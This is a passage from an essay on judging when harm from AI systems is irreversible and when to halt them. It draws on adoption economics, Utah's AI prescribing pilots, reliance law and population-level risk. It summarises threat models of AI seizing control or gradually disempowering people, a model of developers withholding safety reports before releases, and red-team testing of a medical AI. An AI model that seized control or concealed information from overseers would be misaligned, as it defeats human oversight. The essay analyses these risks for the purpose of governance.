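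When a yes-or-no step cannot be undone, people who expect to learn more should keep more options open, because learning adds to the value of waiting and nothing to the value of acting. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information does not always favor keeping more options open. His condition, as Graham-Tomasi applies it to natural resources, is that the value of preserving one more unit must be a convex function of people's beliefs. Better information spreads out the beliefs people might end up with. If the function is convex, this spreading raises the average value of preserving a unit, so people preserve more. If it is not convex, they may preserve less.

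Changing the numbers in the pension example shows how information can favour deploying over waiting. Let the probability of a flaw be 0.6 and the exit cost £12 million. Without learning, the fund's best plan after deploying is to exit regardless, for a total of $10 - 12 = -2$, so it should not deploy. Now suppose the fund will learn the truth whether it deploys or waits. Deploying is worth $10 + 0.4 \times 40 - 0.6 \times 12 = 18.8$, and waiting is worth $0.4 \times 40 = 16$. The fund should now deploy, because it expects to find out whether it needs to exit. Good monitoring can therefore be a reason to deploy sooner, at least where exit is cheap.

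### Economic models of AI adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Their example is that it might be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools, even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

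Society should adopt the new technology in a given sector if

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta - \alpha)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right].$$

The left side is the immediate gain, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It combines the current probability $\mu$ of a disaster, the rate $\lambda$ at which a disaster would arrive, the probability $\eta$ that the sector cannot switch back, and the damage $\delta$. The discount rate is $\rho$, and the growth rates are $g_N$ and $g_O$. If every sector could switch back, $\eta$ and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

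Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In the numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster that is coming arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the long-run gains. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, however, faster growth favours faster adoption.

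The delays are so long partly because learning in the example is slow. After 20 quiet years, the probability of a disaster has fallen only to about 8%. More importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they also list learning from early adoption as a question for future work.

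Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full-scale adoption in the first period. If adoption is reversible, learning always favours faster adoption, because people can only find a problem by using the technology and can stop once they find it. If adoption is irreversible, learning can favour faster or slower adoption, depending on how likely the decision-maker initially thought harm was. For example, if the harm is three times as large as the benefit and there is no discounting, someone who puts the probability of harm at 25% would adopt fully if they could not learn anything, but should hold adoption to 75% of full scale if they can. Someone who puts it at 35% would not adopt at all if they could not learn, but should adopt at about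 46% of full scale to learn.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without real-world use. When adoption is irreversible, lab learning either favours delay or makes no difference. He thinks it works well for products like drugs and buildings, but less well where AI interacts with human behaviour, because a laboratory can't reproduce how people adapt over time. Harm through reliance usually involves such interaction. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, concludes that "the case for a pause is a case for learning" about harms during it. A halt without an investigation does poorly by that standard.

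Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator and may ignore some of the harm to others. They prove that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that changes as information comes in, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result in the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however much harm it ignores. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap, society does at least as well, because the firm is keeping options open that society values too. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposed a fixed tax on risky research along with a hard limit on experimentation, which they compared to regulatory sandboxes.

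In this model, a halt is a period in which the cap does not rise. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. This is encouraging for anyone worried about definitional drift, but the proof assumes a regulator who cares about society as a whole. It doesn't cover a pension fund that sets its own halt condition, because the fund loses money while the assistant is off and so has a different incentive.

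They also don't think that speed limits are necessarily due yet. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. But how things turned out is only weak evidence about whether a pause was the right decision. In the pension example, waiting is the right choice even though the assistant will turn out to have been sound seven times in ten.

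All of these models depend on information reaching the person who decides. In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models a firm that controls how often it publishes noisy signals about performance and safety. When publishing is cheap enough, the firm does best by not publishing at certain points, and the model predicts that it will publish less before a major release. A regulator that relies on the developer's own reports may therefore learn least just before the step that is hardest to reverse. A halt condition could allow for this by treating a missing report as a tripwire.

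### The same theory as a reason to delay regulation

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses option theory to argue against passing AI laws early. A regulator can act now or wait until it knows more, and passing a law too soon gives up the option to wait. He adds that plenty of protection would remain in the meantime, since the US government already has consumer protection law, the power to recall products, and more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. When technology moves faster than the law, he thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

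The logic is sound, and it applies to any commitment that is hard to reverse. Whether it favours delaying regulation depends on which commitment is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a law, although this takes time and companies will already have spent money on complying, whereas nobody can undo a swap after 30 days. Rinehart's argument is most convincing where the harms are easy to repair and the proposed rules would create institutions that are hard to dismantle, and much less convincing in the opposite case.

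Waiting to see where problems arise also means letting some people experience them. This produces useful information only if somebody records what happened to those people, and the existing powers Rinehart lists do not guarantee that. He also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. That could support capability testing, which is a form of detection, but detecting a catastrophe afterward would be of little use.

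His argument is weaker against a halt condition than against most regulation, because a halt condition restricts nothing until a tripwire goes off, and a temporary halt is easier to reverse than a licensing system. People who tie the tripwire to evidence of harm are already doing much of what he recommends, which is to hold a power in reserve and use it when they know more.

### Learning under limited exposure in Utah

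In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It is one of three new AI pilots in the state, and the others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The pilot runs for one year (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

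Much of this matches the theory. Starting with acne resembles a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman analyse, in which a regulator first allows the new technology where the possible damage is small. In the first stage, the physician also sees what the AI would have prescribed and can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, so the state gets some of the benefit of learning from deployment at very little risk.

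But a few hundred patients can reveal only fairly common problems. If a serious error affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among the first 500. The physicians might also miss harms that do not show up in the prescription, such as a patient who stops seeing a dermatologist because the app seems good enough.

The pilot's stages of review depend on the number of patients, which measures learning by doing. But some problems, such as the delayed side effects Koh and Sanguanmoo mention, take time to appear however many people are involved. If 500 patients signed up in the first fortnight, the pilot could reach its lightest stage of review before anyone knew how the first of them had responded to treatment. A rule that required both 500 patients and, say, three months would deal with such problems better.

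In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. An error that affects one in 1,000 patients has about a 71% chance of appearing at least once among those 1,250. The larger number of reviews makes sense because a mistake with a diabetes drug can do more damage than one with an acne cream.

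The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes what the state had learned after about three months of the pilot. The pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office judged that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

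This is limited evidence that the AI can safely work alone, because clinicians were still authorising everything. It is better evidence that the state can collect the information it needs before it loosens control. The Office says it may require changes if the risks it observes warrant them, but its public summary gives no error rate that would trigger a change. The state has set in advance the number of patients required before review loosens, and it could also set how many errors would tighten review or stop the pilot.

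The Office also chose to measure safety first and leave most measures of benefit for later phases. That order is reasonable for protecting patients. But if a serious error turned up early, the Office would have to estimate what patients would lose from a halt using only anecdotes, such as reports that they value round-the-clock availability.

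## The view that harm is irreversible when people cannot resume their former position

Quasi-option value calculations add up gains and losses across everyone, so a large enough benefit to other members can outweigh one woman's lost pension. Courts that deal with broken promises and careless advice instead consider what an individual did because of someone else's words, and whether that person can go back. By this standard, harm from an AI system is irreversible when someone has acted on the system's output and can no longer resume the position they gave up.

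### What a court can restore

Much of the vocabulary comes from Fuller and Perdue's *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936), which distinguishes three interests a court can protect after someone breaks a promise. The court protects the *restitution interest* by making the promisor hand back whatever they gained from the reliance of the promisee (the person who received the promise). It protects the *reliance interest* by undoing the harm that relying caused, so that the promisee is as well off as before the promise. It protects the *expectation interest* by putting the promisee where they would have been if the promisor had kept their word.

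Suppose a buyer pays a £1,000 deposit on a plot of land and £300 for a check of the seller's title, and the plot is worth £5,000 more than the agreed price. If the seller backs out, the restitution interest is £1,000, the reliance interest is £1,300 and the expectation interest is £6,000.

Fuller and Perdue thought that the case for a court to step in is strongest when one person loses a unit and the other gains it, because the gap between them grows by two units. The case is weaker when the promisee loses a unit and nobody gains it, because the gap grows by only one. It is weakest when someone only expected a benefit, because they have lost something they never had. Yet courts normally award the expectation interest, partly because losses from reliance are hard to prove. Reliance consists of many small acts and of opportunities that people passed up. A doctor who charges for a missed appointment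 can rarely show which other patient would have taken the slot, so the full fee is a reasonable stand-in for the loss. Awarding the expectation interest also discourages people from breaking promises. Fuller and Perdue compare this to fining a driver who goes through a stop light when no other vehicle is in sight.

In the pension example, the member's reliance interest is the £60,000 she lost by swapping. Her restitution interest is the same amount if the fund keeps what she lost. The expectation interest does not help her, because the assistant understated what she was giving up. If its answer had been true, her old pension would never have had yearly rises, and she would have lost less by swapping it. So the natural baseline for false information is the position the person would have been in without it.

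### When a promise becomes binding in the United States

American courts normally enforce a promise only if the promisee gave something in exchange. The main exception, section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, has four elements. The Restatement is an influential summary of American contract law, and Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* reprints section 90 with its commentary.

There must be a *promise*. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a woman in Maine spent about $200,000 building a house on her parents' land after the family had talked for years about the land one day being hers. The trial judge found the parents' statements too vague to enforce because nobody had settled the boundaries. Maine's highest court sent the case back because the judge had not also considered the parents' actions, including her father's agreeing to the site and doing much of the building himself.

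The promisor should *reasonably expect* the promise to make someone act or hold back. That person can be a third party, which matters for chains of reliance like the one in the pension example. A fund can easily foresee that a 65-year-old with a lump sum will give some of it to her children, but it's harder to foresee that the seller of her son's flat will move house.

The promise must *actually* lead someone to act or hold back, except where it is a charitable pledge or a marriage settlement.

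Finally, *injustice* must be unavoidable unless a court enforces the promise. Under the commentary, courts consider how reasonable, definite and substantial the reliance was, and how formally the promise was made. They can also limit the remedy. In one illustration, a radio distributor mistakenly tells an applicant that the manufacturer has accepted him as a dealer. The applicant spends $1,150 preparing, then receives no franchise. He can recover the $1,150, but not the profit he would have made on the radios. This resembles the AI case because the distributor's main mistake was to pass on false information.

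Another illustration, about a pension, closely resembles *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Company*, which the St. Louis Court of Appeals decided in 1959. In 1947, the company's board promised Anna Feinberg, who had worked there since she was 17, a pension of $200 a month for life, starting whenever she chose to retire. She retired 18 months later, at 57 and in good health. In 1956, the company, which had come to see the pension as a gift, sent her a cheque for only $100. She refused it and sued.

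The court agreed with the company that neither her past service nor the extra 18 months of work made the promise binding, because the board had not asked for the extra work in return. It held that the promise was binding because she had left a well-paid job in reliance on it. By the time the company cut the payments she was 63, and the court thought it "virtually impossible" for a woman of that age to find satisfactory work. The company pointed out that she learned she had cancer only after the payments stopped. The court held that this made no difference because its decision rested on her having given up the job.

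The company's promise stayed the same between 1949 and 1956, but her chances of getting a comparable job shrank. She could perhaps have gone back a month after retiring but not at 63, and nobody could say exactly when it became too late. A 30-day right to cancel is unusual because it ends on a definite date.

### The English rule on going back

English judges address the problem by deciding when a promisor may change their mind. *The Future of Promissory Estoppel in Singapore Law* (Yeo, 2012) describes the traditional doctrine, which applies when one party to an existing legal relationship promises not to enforce a right and the other relies on the promise to their detriment. A court will then stop the first party from going back on the promise to the extent that doing so would be unfair. The right is usually only suspended, but it is lost permanently if later events make it impossible, or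 highly unfair, for the other party to meet their original obligations.

The House of Lords' decision in *Tool Metal Manufacturing Company Ltd v Tungsten Electric Company Ltd* (1955) shows most clearly how suspension works. A patent owner had let a licensee stop making certain payments during the Second World War. In March 1946, the owner made a claim in a lawsuit that showed it wanted the payments to resume, and it later brought a second lawsuit for the money due from January 1947. The licensee objected that it had never received proper notice with an end date. Viscount Simonds held that no date was necessary, because the claim left the licensee in no doubt that the concession was over, and nine months was ample time to readjust. He also stressed that an act of indulgence alone creates no rights; the promise matters only because it led the other side to alter its position.

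In 1964, the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, gave the rule its best-known form in *Ajayi v Briscoe*, a Nigerian dispute over payments for lorries. Estates Gazette's *Fontana NV v Mautner* quotes the decision's three qualifications to the rule. The promisee must have altered their position. The promisor can withdraw the promise by giving reasonable notice that gives the promisee a reasonable opportunity to resume their position. The promise becomes "final and irrevocable" only if the promisee cannot resume that position.

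*Fontana* shows how strictly an English judge can apply the first qualification. Jack Mautner had rented a flat in London's Park Lane since 1952. His wife was severely ill and almost completely bedridden, and her doctor thought that moving her somewhere unfamiliar would be extremely bad for her. In 1977, the landlord's representative told Mautner that he could stay as long as he wished. The landlord later gave him notice to quit, and Mautner lost in court. He had always believed that no judge would evict him and would have stayed whatever the representative said, so he had not acted, or refrained from acting, because of the promise.

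The judgment also helps with deciding when to look for detriment. Lord Denning, who revived the doctrine in the 1940s, had suggested that detriment was unnecessary because people who rely on a concession usually benefit from it, for instance by paying less. The judge in *Fontana* thought Denning was looking at the wrong moment, because relying on a concession nearly always feels like a benefit at first, and the detriment appears only when the promisor tries to go back on it. Similarly, our pension member is pleased with her £250,000 until somebody explains what she gave up. A halt condition triggered by complaints will therefore detect this kind of harm late. The number of members who sign within a week of talking to the assistant would be a much earlier sign.

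Judges disagree about how much reliance is enough. Yeo describes a Singapore case in which a bank promised a client 48 hours to respond whenever it demanded more collateral, but closed his trades sooner. The High Court found no detriment, because he couldn't have raised the money in 48 hours anyway. The Court of Appeal found that he had changed his position much earlier, by giving the bank extra business and collateral that he might have withheld without the promise. It added that the bank's benefit would have been enough.

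Countries also differ on whether a promisee can sue on the promise alone. An English promisee can use the promise only as a defence or to support another claim, whereas section 90 lets an American promisee sue on it directly. Australia's highest court also allowed a direct claim in *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988), where a landowner demolished his buildings believing that a retailer was about to sign a lease. The retailer knew about the demolition, told its lawyers to go slow, and then withdrew.

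### A definition based on the person affected

Under the *Ajayi* rule, harm is irreversible when the person cannot resume their former position, regardless of the system or the wording of its answer. The same mistaken answer does no harm to a pension member who is still deciding, reversible harm to one who signed yesterday, and irreversible harm to one who has signed and spent the money.

This definition also avoids some of the problems that other definitions have. It excludes members who would have taken the lump sum without the assistant because, like Mautner, they did not rely on it. Restoring the member's position doesn't require anyone to take the flat away from her son. The definition also takes time into account, because the promisor must give reasonable notice. Someone may be able to undo a harm with three weeks' warning but not with three days'.

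Applying this rule to AI is an inference. The judges were deciding whether one party could enforce a right against another, and if they found that someone could not resume their former position, this counted in favour of holding the promisor to the promise. Nobody can hold an assistant to a false statement about a pension in this way, because enforcing the statement would not give the member her yearly rises. Only the way of telling whether someone can still go back carries over to AI.

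### Careless statements

Most AI advice is closer to a statement of fact than to a promise, and courts have separate rules for statements of fact. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency was personally liable for the cost of orders it had placed for a client. It asked its bank to check whether the client was financially sound, and the client's bank sent back favourable references. The agency relied on them and lost £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that someone who gives careless information can be liable for financial loss even without a contract. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Outline answers to essay questions*, it based this liability on reasonable reliance on the speaker's skill and judgement, and the courts have since also described the basis as the speaker's "assumption of responsibility". The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given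 the references "without responsibility".

The American version is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. It covers people who supply false information in the course of their business to guide others in business transactions, and who fail to take reasonable care. They are liable for financial loss from justifiable reliance, but only to the people they meant to guide or knew the information would reach, and only for the kind of transaction they had in mind.

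The limit reflects a worry that Judge Benjamin Cardozo expressed in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants had certified the balance sheet of a company that turned out to be insolvent, and a lender they had never dealt with relied on it. Cardozo refused to hold them liable for carelessness, because one slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

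This worry is about damages, and it has much less force against a halt, because stopping a system does not make its operator owe money to everyone who relied on it. An indeterminate class may even be a reason to stop sooner, since an operator can't warn people it can't identify. The pension fund can phone every member, but the operator of a public chatbot that people use without an account can't reach someone who has already read a wrong answer, so it can protect only people who have not asked yet.

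### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, applied these rules to a case involving a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the page it linked to said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for a total of CA$1,630.36, applied for the reduction, and did not get it.

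Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It was reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, even though the correct rule was one click away, because customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is more trustworthy than another.

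The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. It awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Moffatt would have saved the same amount if the chatbot's answer had been true, so the reliance and expectation interests are equal here, assuming that Moffatt would have applied before flying without the false statement.

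The dates matter more for a halt condition. Moffatt flew out on November 12 and back on November 18, so there was at most a week in which to restore their former position. Moffatt first applied for the reduced fare on November 17, when a quick reply might still have helped with the return flight. On February 8, 89 days after the chatbot's original answer, the airline admitted that the answer was misleading and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. By then nobody could undo the trip, but a modest payment could make up for the loss. So people can sometimes resume an equivalent position even when the action cannot be reversed.

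One tribunal decision is weak support for a general rule. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a mailing list of legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases to follow. The case was also easier to decide than it might have been, because Air Canada referred to contract terms that might have protected it but never showed them to the tribunal. In the discussion that Daly (2024) forwarded to the same list, one participant wondered whether such terms would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

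### Turning the doctrine into a halt condition

None of these cases contains a rule for stopping a system, but the parts combine into one fairly naturally. An operator would suspend the system's answers on a subject if:

1. there is credible evidence that the answers are false or misleading;
2. people are acting on them, or holding back because of them; and
3. a correction might not reach those people while they can still resume their former position.

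The system could resume once its answers are right again or the operator can correct them fast enough. Whether or not the system halts, the operator would contact the people who have already acted, because the *Ajayi* rule is about their opportunity to go back.

Let $w$ be the number of days after acting that a person can still go back, and let $c$ be the number of days the operator needs to confirm the error and reach them. Under the third condition, someone who acted $a$ days ago is safe if $a + c < w$. For someone who acts today, this becomes $c < w$.

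This resembles the halt condition from the economic argument, except that $w$ is the time each person actually has rather than a legal deadline. When deciding whether the harm is irreversible, the operator also cannot offset one member's loss with benefits to the others. It could still weigh the halting cost afterwards, when deciding how to respond.

### One pension member on day 10 and day 40

Our member signed on day 3, counting from the assistant's first wrong answer, and gave her son £80,000 on day 15, so her $w$ was 12 days.

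Suppose another member complains on day 10. If the fund needs three days to check the answers and one day to phone everyone who signed, then $c = 4$. She signed seven days before the complaint, and $7 + 4 = 11$, which is less than 12. The fund phones her on day 14, while she still has all the money and can cancel. If her 12 days are typical, the fund could leave the assistant running for those four days without breaking the rule.

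The result is different if the check takes 20 days, which is within the 30-day cancellation period but longer than her 12 days. The fund should then stop the assistant from answering questions about swaps and warn recent signers immediately, before it knows whether the complaint is right. *Tool Metal* gives some support for such an early warning, because the patent owner's notice was sufficient even though it gave no date and may have asked for too much. A phone call asking members not to spend the money for three weeks would keep $w$ from running out and would cost far less than a pension.

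On day 40, she can no longer resume her position by herself, because her right to cancel ended a week ago and she has only £170,000 of the £250,000 she would have to return. The fund could still waive its deadline and accept the £170,000, which would restore 68% of her old pension, or £8,160 of the original £12,000 a year, with the yearly rises. She would still have lost £19,200 on the part of the pension she swapped for the £80,000. If the fund paid her that as well, it would have spent £60,000 in total, and she would be about as well off as if she had kept her pension and given her son £80,000 from it.

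That may not be a full remedy. If she made the gift only because she thought she could afford it, the wrong answer caused the gift as well as the swap, and restoring her whole pension costs £140,000. Either way, whether the harm is reversible depends on whether the fund's help counts. The cases don't settle this, because in most of them the person who could help was refusing to. If operators could count any help they might conceivably give, a rich operator could call almost every financial harm reversible while paying nobody. A safer rule would count only help that the operator has promised in advance and set money aside for.

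Switching the assistant off on day 40 doesn't help her. It is also no more urgent for new members than it was on day 10, since $c$ and $w$ are the same for someone who signs on either day. But by day 40 the fund has new evidence. Finding a member who can't go back shows that its estimate of $w$ was too generous or its checks were too slow, so the first such case would make a sensible tripwire.

### Does an AI system make promises?

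Contract doctrine depends on a promise, and the fund's assistant didn't make one when it described a pension and left something out. 33 Bedford Row's *Promissory Estoppel (Collatory Case)* also notes that English courts look for clear and unequivocal encouragement, and that silence alone generally isn't enough. But many AI answers are hedged, and many of the worst errors are omissions.

The law on careless statements covers much of this gap. It applies to facts as well as promises, and an answer that gives a pension's starting amount but omits its yearly rises is misleading, while saying nothing would not be. *Feinberg* quotes Samuel Williston, the scholar who named promissory estoppel, on the difference between relying on a promise and relying on a misstatement of fact. That difference hardly matters for a halt, because the member's ability to get her pension back is the same whether she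 lost it through a broken promise or a wrong number.

The promise cases fit one kind of output better. If a company tells users that its assistant will remain available, they may give up other sources of help, and the *Ajayi* rule would then support requiring the company to give reasonable notice before withdrawing it.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer defeated the claim in *Hedley Byrne*, and most AI products carry one. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia defamation case, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received a false accusation against a radio host. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of its warnings about mistakes and because the journalist had not believed the answer. Similar reasoning can protect human institutions. In a case included in Open Casebook's *Additional Cases*, the trial judge found that an applicant for professional certification had been unreasonable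 to rely on a letter from the certifying board.

So if a halt condition copied the legal rule exactly, an operator could disable it just by adding a disclaimer. If the fund put "check important information" under every answer, no member's reliance would count.

The best reply is that courts use reasonableness to decide who should pay, and a halt condition serves a different purpose. A member who ignored a warning may have a weak claim for damages, but she has still lost her pension. A halt condition should depend on whether people actually rely on the assistant, which the fund can measure. If half of those who ask it about a swap sign within a week without speaking to anyone else, the warning isn't working. Some courts already disregard disclaimers. In *Smith v Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on one against the buyer of a modest house, who had predictably trusted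 the survey without getting another.

Dropping the reasonableness requirement altogether would go too far, because among a million users, someone will act on almost any output, even an obvious joke. An operator could reasonably ignore careless reliance when it is rare but count it when it is common, because the operator can foresee common reliance.

### One claimant afterwards, or thousands beforehand

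A judge hears one person's case after the loss, with documents and witnesses. Anna Feinberg testified that she would not have retired without the pension, and Mautner's own evidence showed that he had not relied on the landlord. The fund has to decide before most of the losses happen, about members it has not spoken to. Each member has a different $w$. One will spend the money on the first day, and another will leave it in the bank for a year.

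This is the hardest problem for the reliance view, and the replies only partly solve it. The fund can survey a sample of members to estimate how soon they commit the money. Suppose it phones 100 recent signers and finds that ten had committed some of the money within five days and half within 20. The fund must then confirm an error and reach people within five days to protect nine members in ten, or within 20 days to protect half. The doctrine doesn't settle which target to choose, since a court protects the particular person whose case it is hearing. Protecting everyone would mean halting at the first doubt, because some members will always spend the money on the day it arrives.

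Another partial answer comes from Fuller and Perdue, who thought that courts could sensibly award the value of a promise without making the promisee prove every step of their reliance, because requiring proof would leave real losses uncompensated. An operator could similarly presume that people rely on the system's answers for certain kinds of decision, such as giving up a guaranteed income or letting an appeal deadline pass, and require anyone who wants to keep the system running to show that people are not acting on those answers. The presumption would sometimes be wrong and cause an unnecessary halt.

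But Fuller and Perdue defended that shortcut for business agreements, where they thought encouraging reliance was useful. They did not see the same general benefit in reliance on every kind of promise. Whether it is good for more people to rely on a pension assistant depends on how often the assistant is right, and on whether members stop checking its answers when they know the fund will rescue them.

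### What the test leaves out

Mrs Mautner faced a move that her doctor thought could seriously harm her, but her husband had no legal defence because he had not relied on the promise. A halt condition based only on reliance would likewise miss harm to people who never act on an AI system's output, such as someone who loses benefits because of a risk score. An operator would need a separate rule for those harms.

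The test can also cover losses too small to justify a halt. Someone who buys the wrong train ticket on a chatbot's advice may be unable to get a refund, but few people would shut down a travel assistant over one ticket. Courts avoid this problem by considering whether reliance was substantial and whether the result is unjust, and injunction law uses the idea of irreparable injury to similar effect. An operator would need something more definite, perhaps a minimum loss per person. The fund could set the minimum at £1,000, which would cover every swap in the example and exclude wasted bus fares. But a £900 loss that one member can easily absorb might leave another unable to pay her rent, so a fixed minimum gives up some of the attention to individual circumstances that made the legal approach attractive.

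## The view that irreversibility must be judged across a whole population

A minimum loss per person excludes harm that is small for each person but large in total. If a wrong answer costs a million people £20 each, nobody reaches the fund's £1,000 minimum, yet together they lose £20 million. That harm is still easy to put right, because someone could repay each person. Some writers on AI risk make the stronger claim that many small effects can add up to a change nobody can undo, even though people could have corrected each effect on its own. A test applied to one case at a time would not detect such a change before it became irreversible.

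The pension fund's assistant could cause irreversible harm even if each member's decision to leave can be reversed at first. Suppose the fund's guaranteed scheme needs at least 5,000 members to stay open, and the assistant's mistake leads people to leave a few at a time. Each of them can cancel within 30 days, but once too many have left, the fund closes the scheme, and a member who signed to leave the day before has no guaranteed pension to go back to. Applying the *Ajayi* test would correctly show that she cannot resume her former position, but only after the scheme had closed.

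### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the usual account, the catastrophe is a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a modest shock causes collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

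The process starts with a local disturbance, such as a bug in one model, which spreads to connected systems. It grows as other systems build on the flawed output or feed it back. Eventually the whole network reaches a threshold at which a small disturbance has very large effects. Her example is set in 2040, after deepfakes have ruined public debate and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments can no longer coordinate a response.

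People gradually lose the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries between shocks, with the system growing more fragile overall. An operator that checked after each incident might therefore keep finding that things had mostly returned to normal.

The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. This interconnection makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild.

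### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss that can happen without a final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour. A government that lives on workers' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, but one that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to. They compare the second kind of government to states that live on oil revenue.

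Competition drives the change, because firms and countries that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. Fixing one part can also weaken another. If a state taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a state that needs them less and less. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible", since people would lose the means they normally use to correct a society's course.

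This drift is hard to catch with any halt condition that monitors outputs, because it can happen even when every AI system does exactly what its operator asked and none of the answers are wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts leave out how people would react. English textile workers, for example, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have more recently fought for rules on AI through their union. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which makes a uniform, global disempowerment less likely. Jedlička's complaint that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who includes self-correction but assumes that it weakens.

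Resistance also does not always restore what people have lost. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and describes how societies get locked into early choices, such as the railway gauge Britain settled by law in 1846. Neither side denies that a society can get stuck, so the dispute is mostly about how likely the drift is and how far it would go.

### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

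Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, tries to say when harm across a population has become irreversible. This "Systemic Irreversibility Baseline" is a little-discussed proposal, which Duseja also posted on an online forum, so it has had little outside criticism. It has three variables:

1. *Non-restorability*: no intervention can return the affected system to a state that works as well as the one before the harm.
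2. *Relational depth*: the harm changes whom people trust, or the standing of institutions, across many decisions and settings.
3. *Distributional diffusion*: the harm spreads through networks faster than a central correction can contain it.

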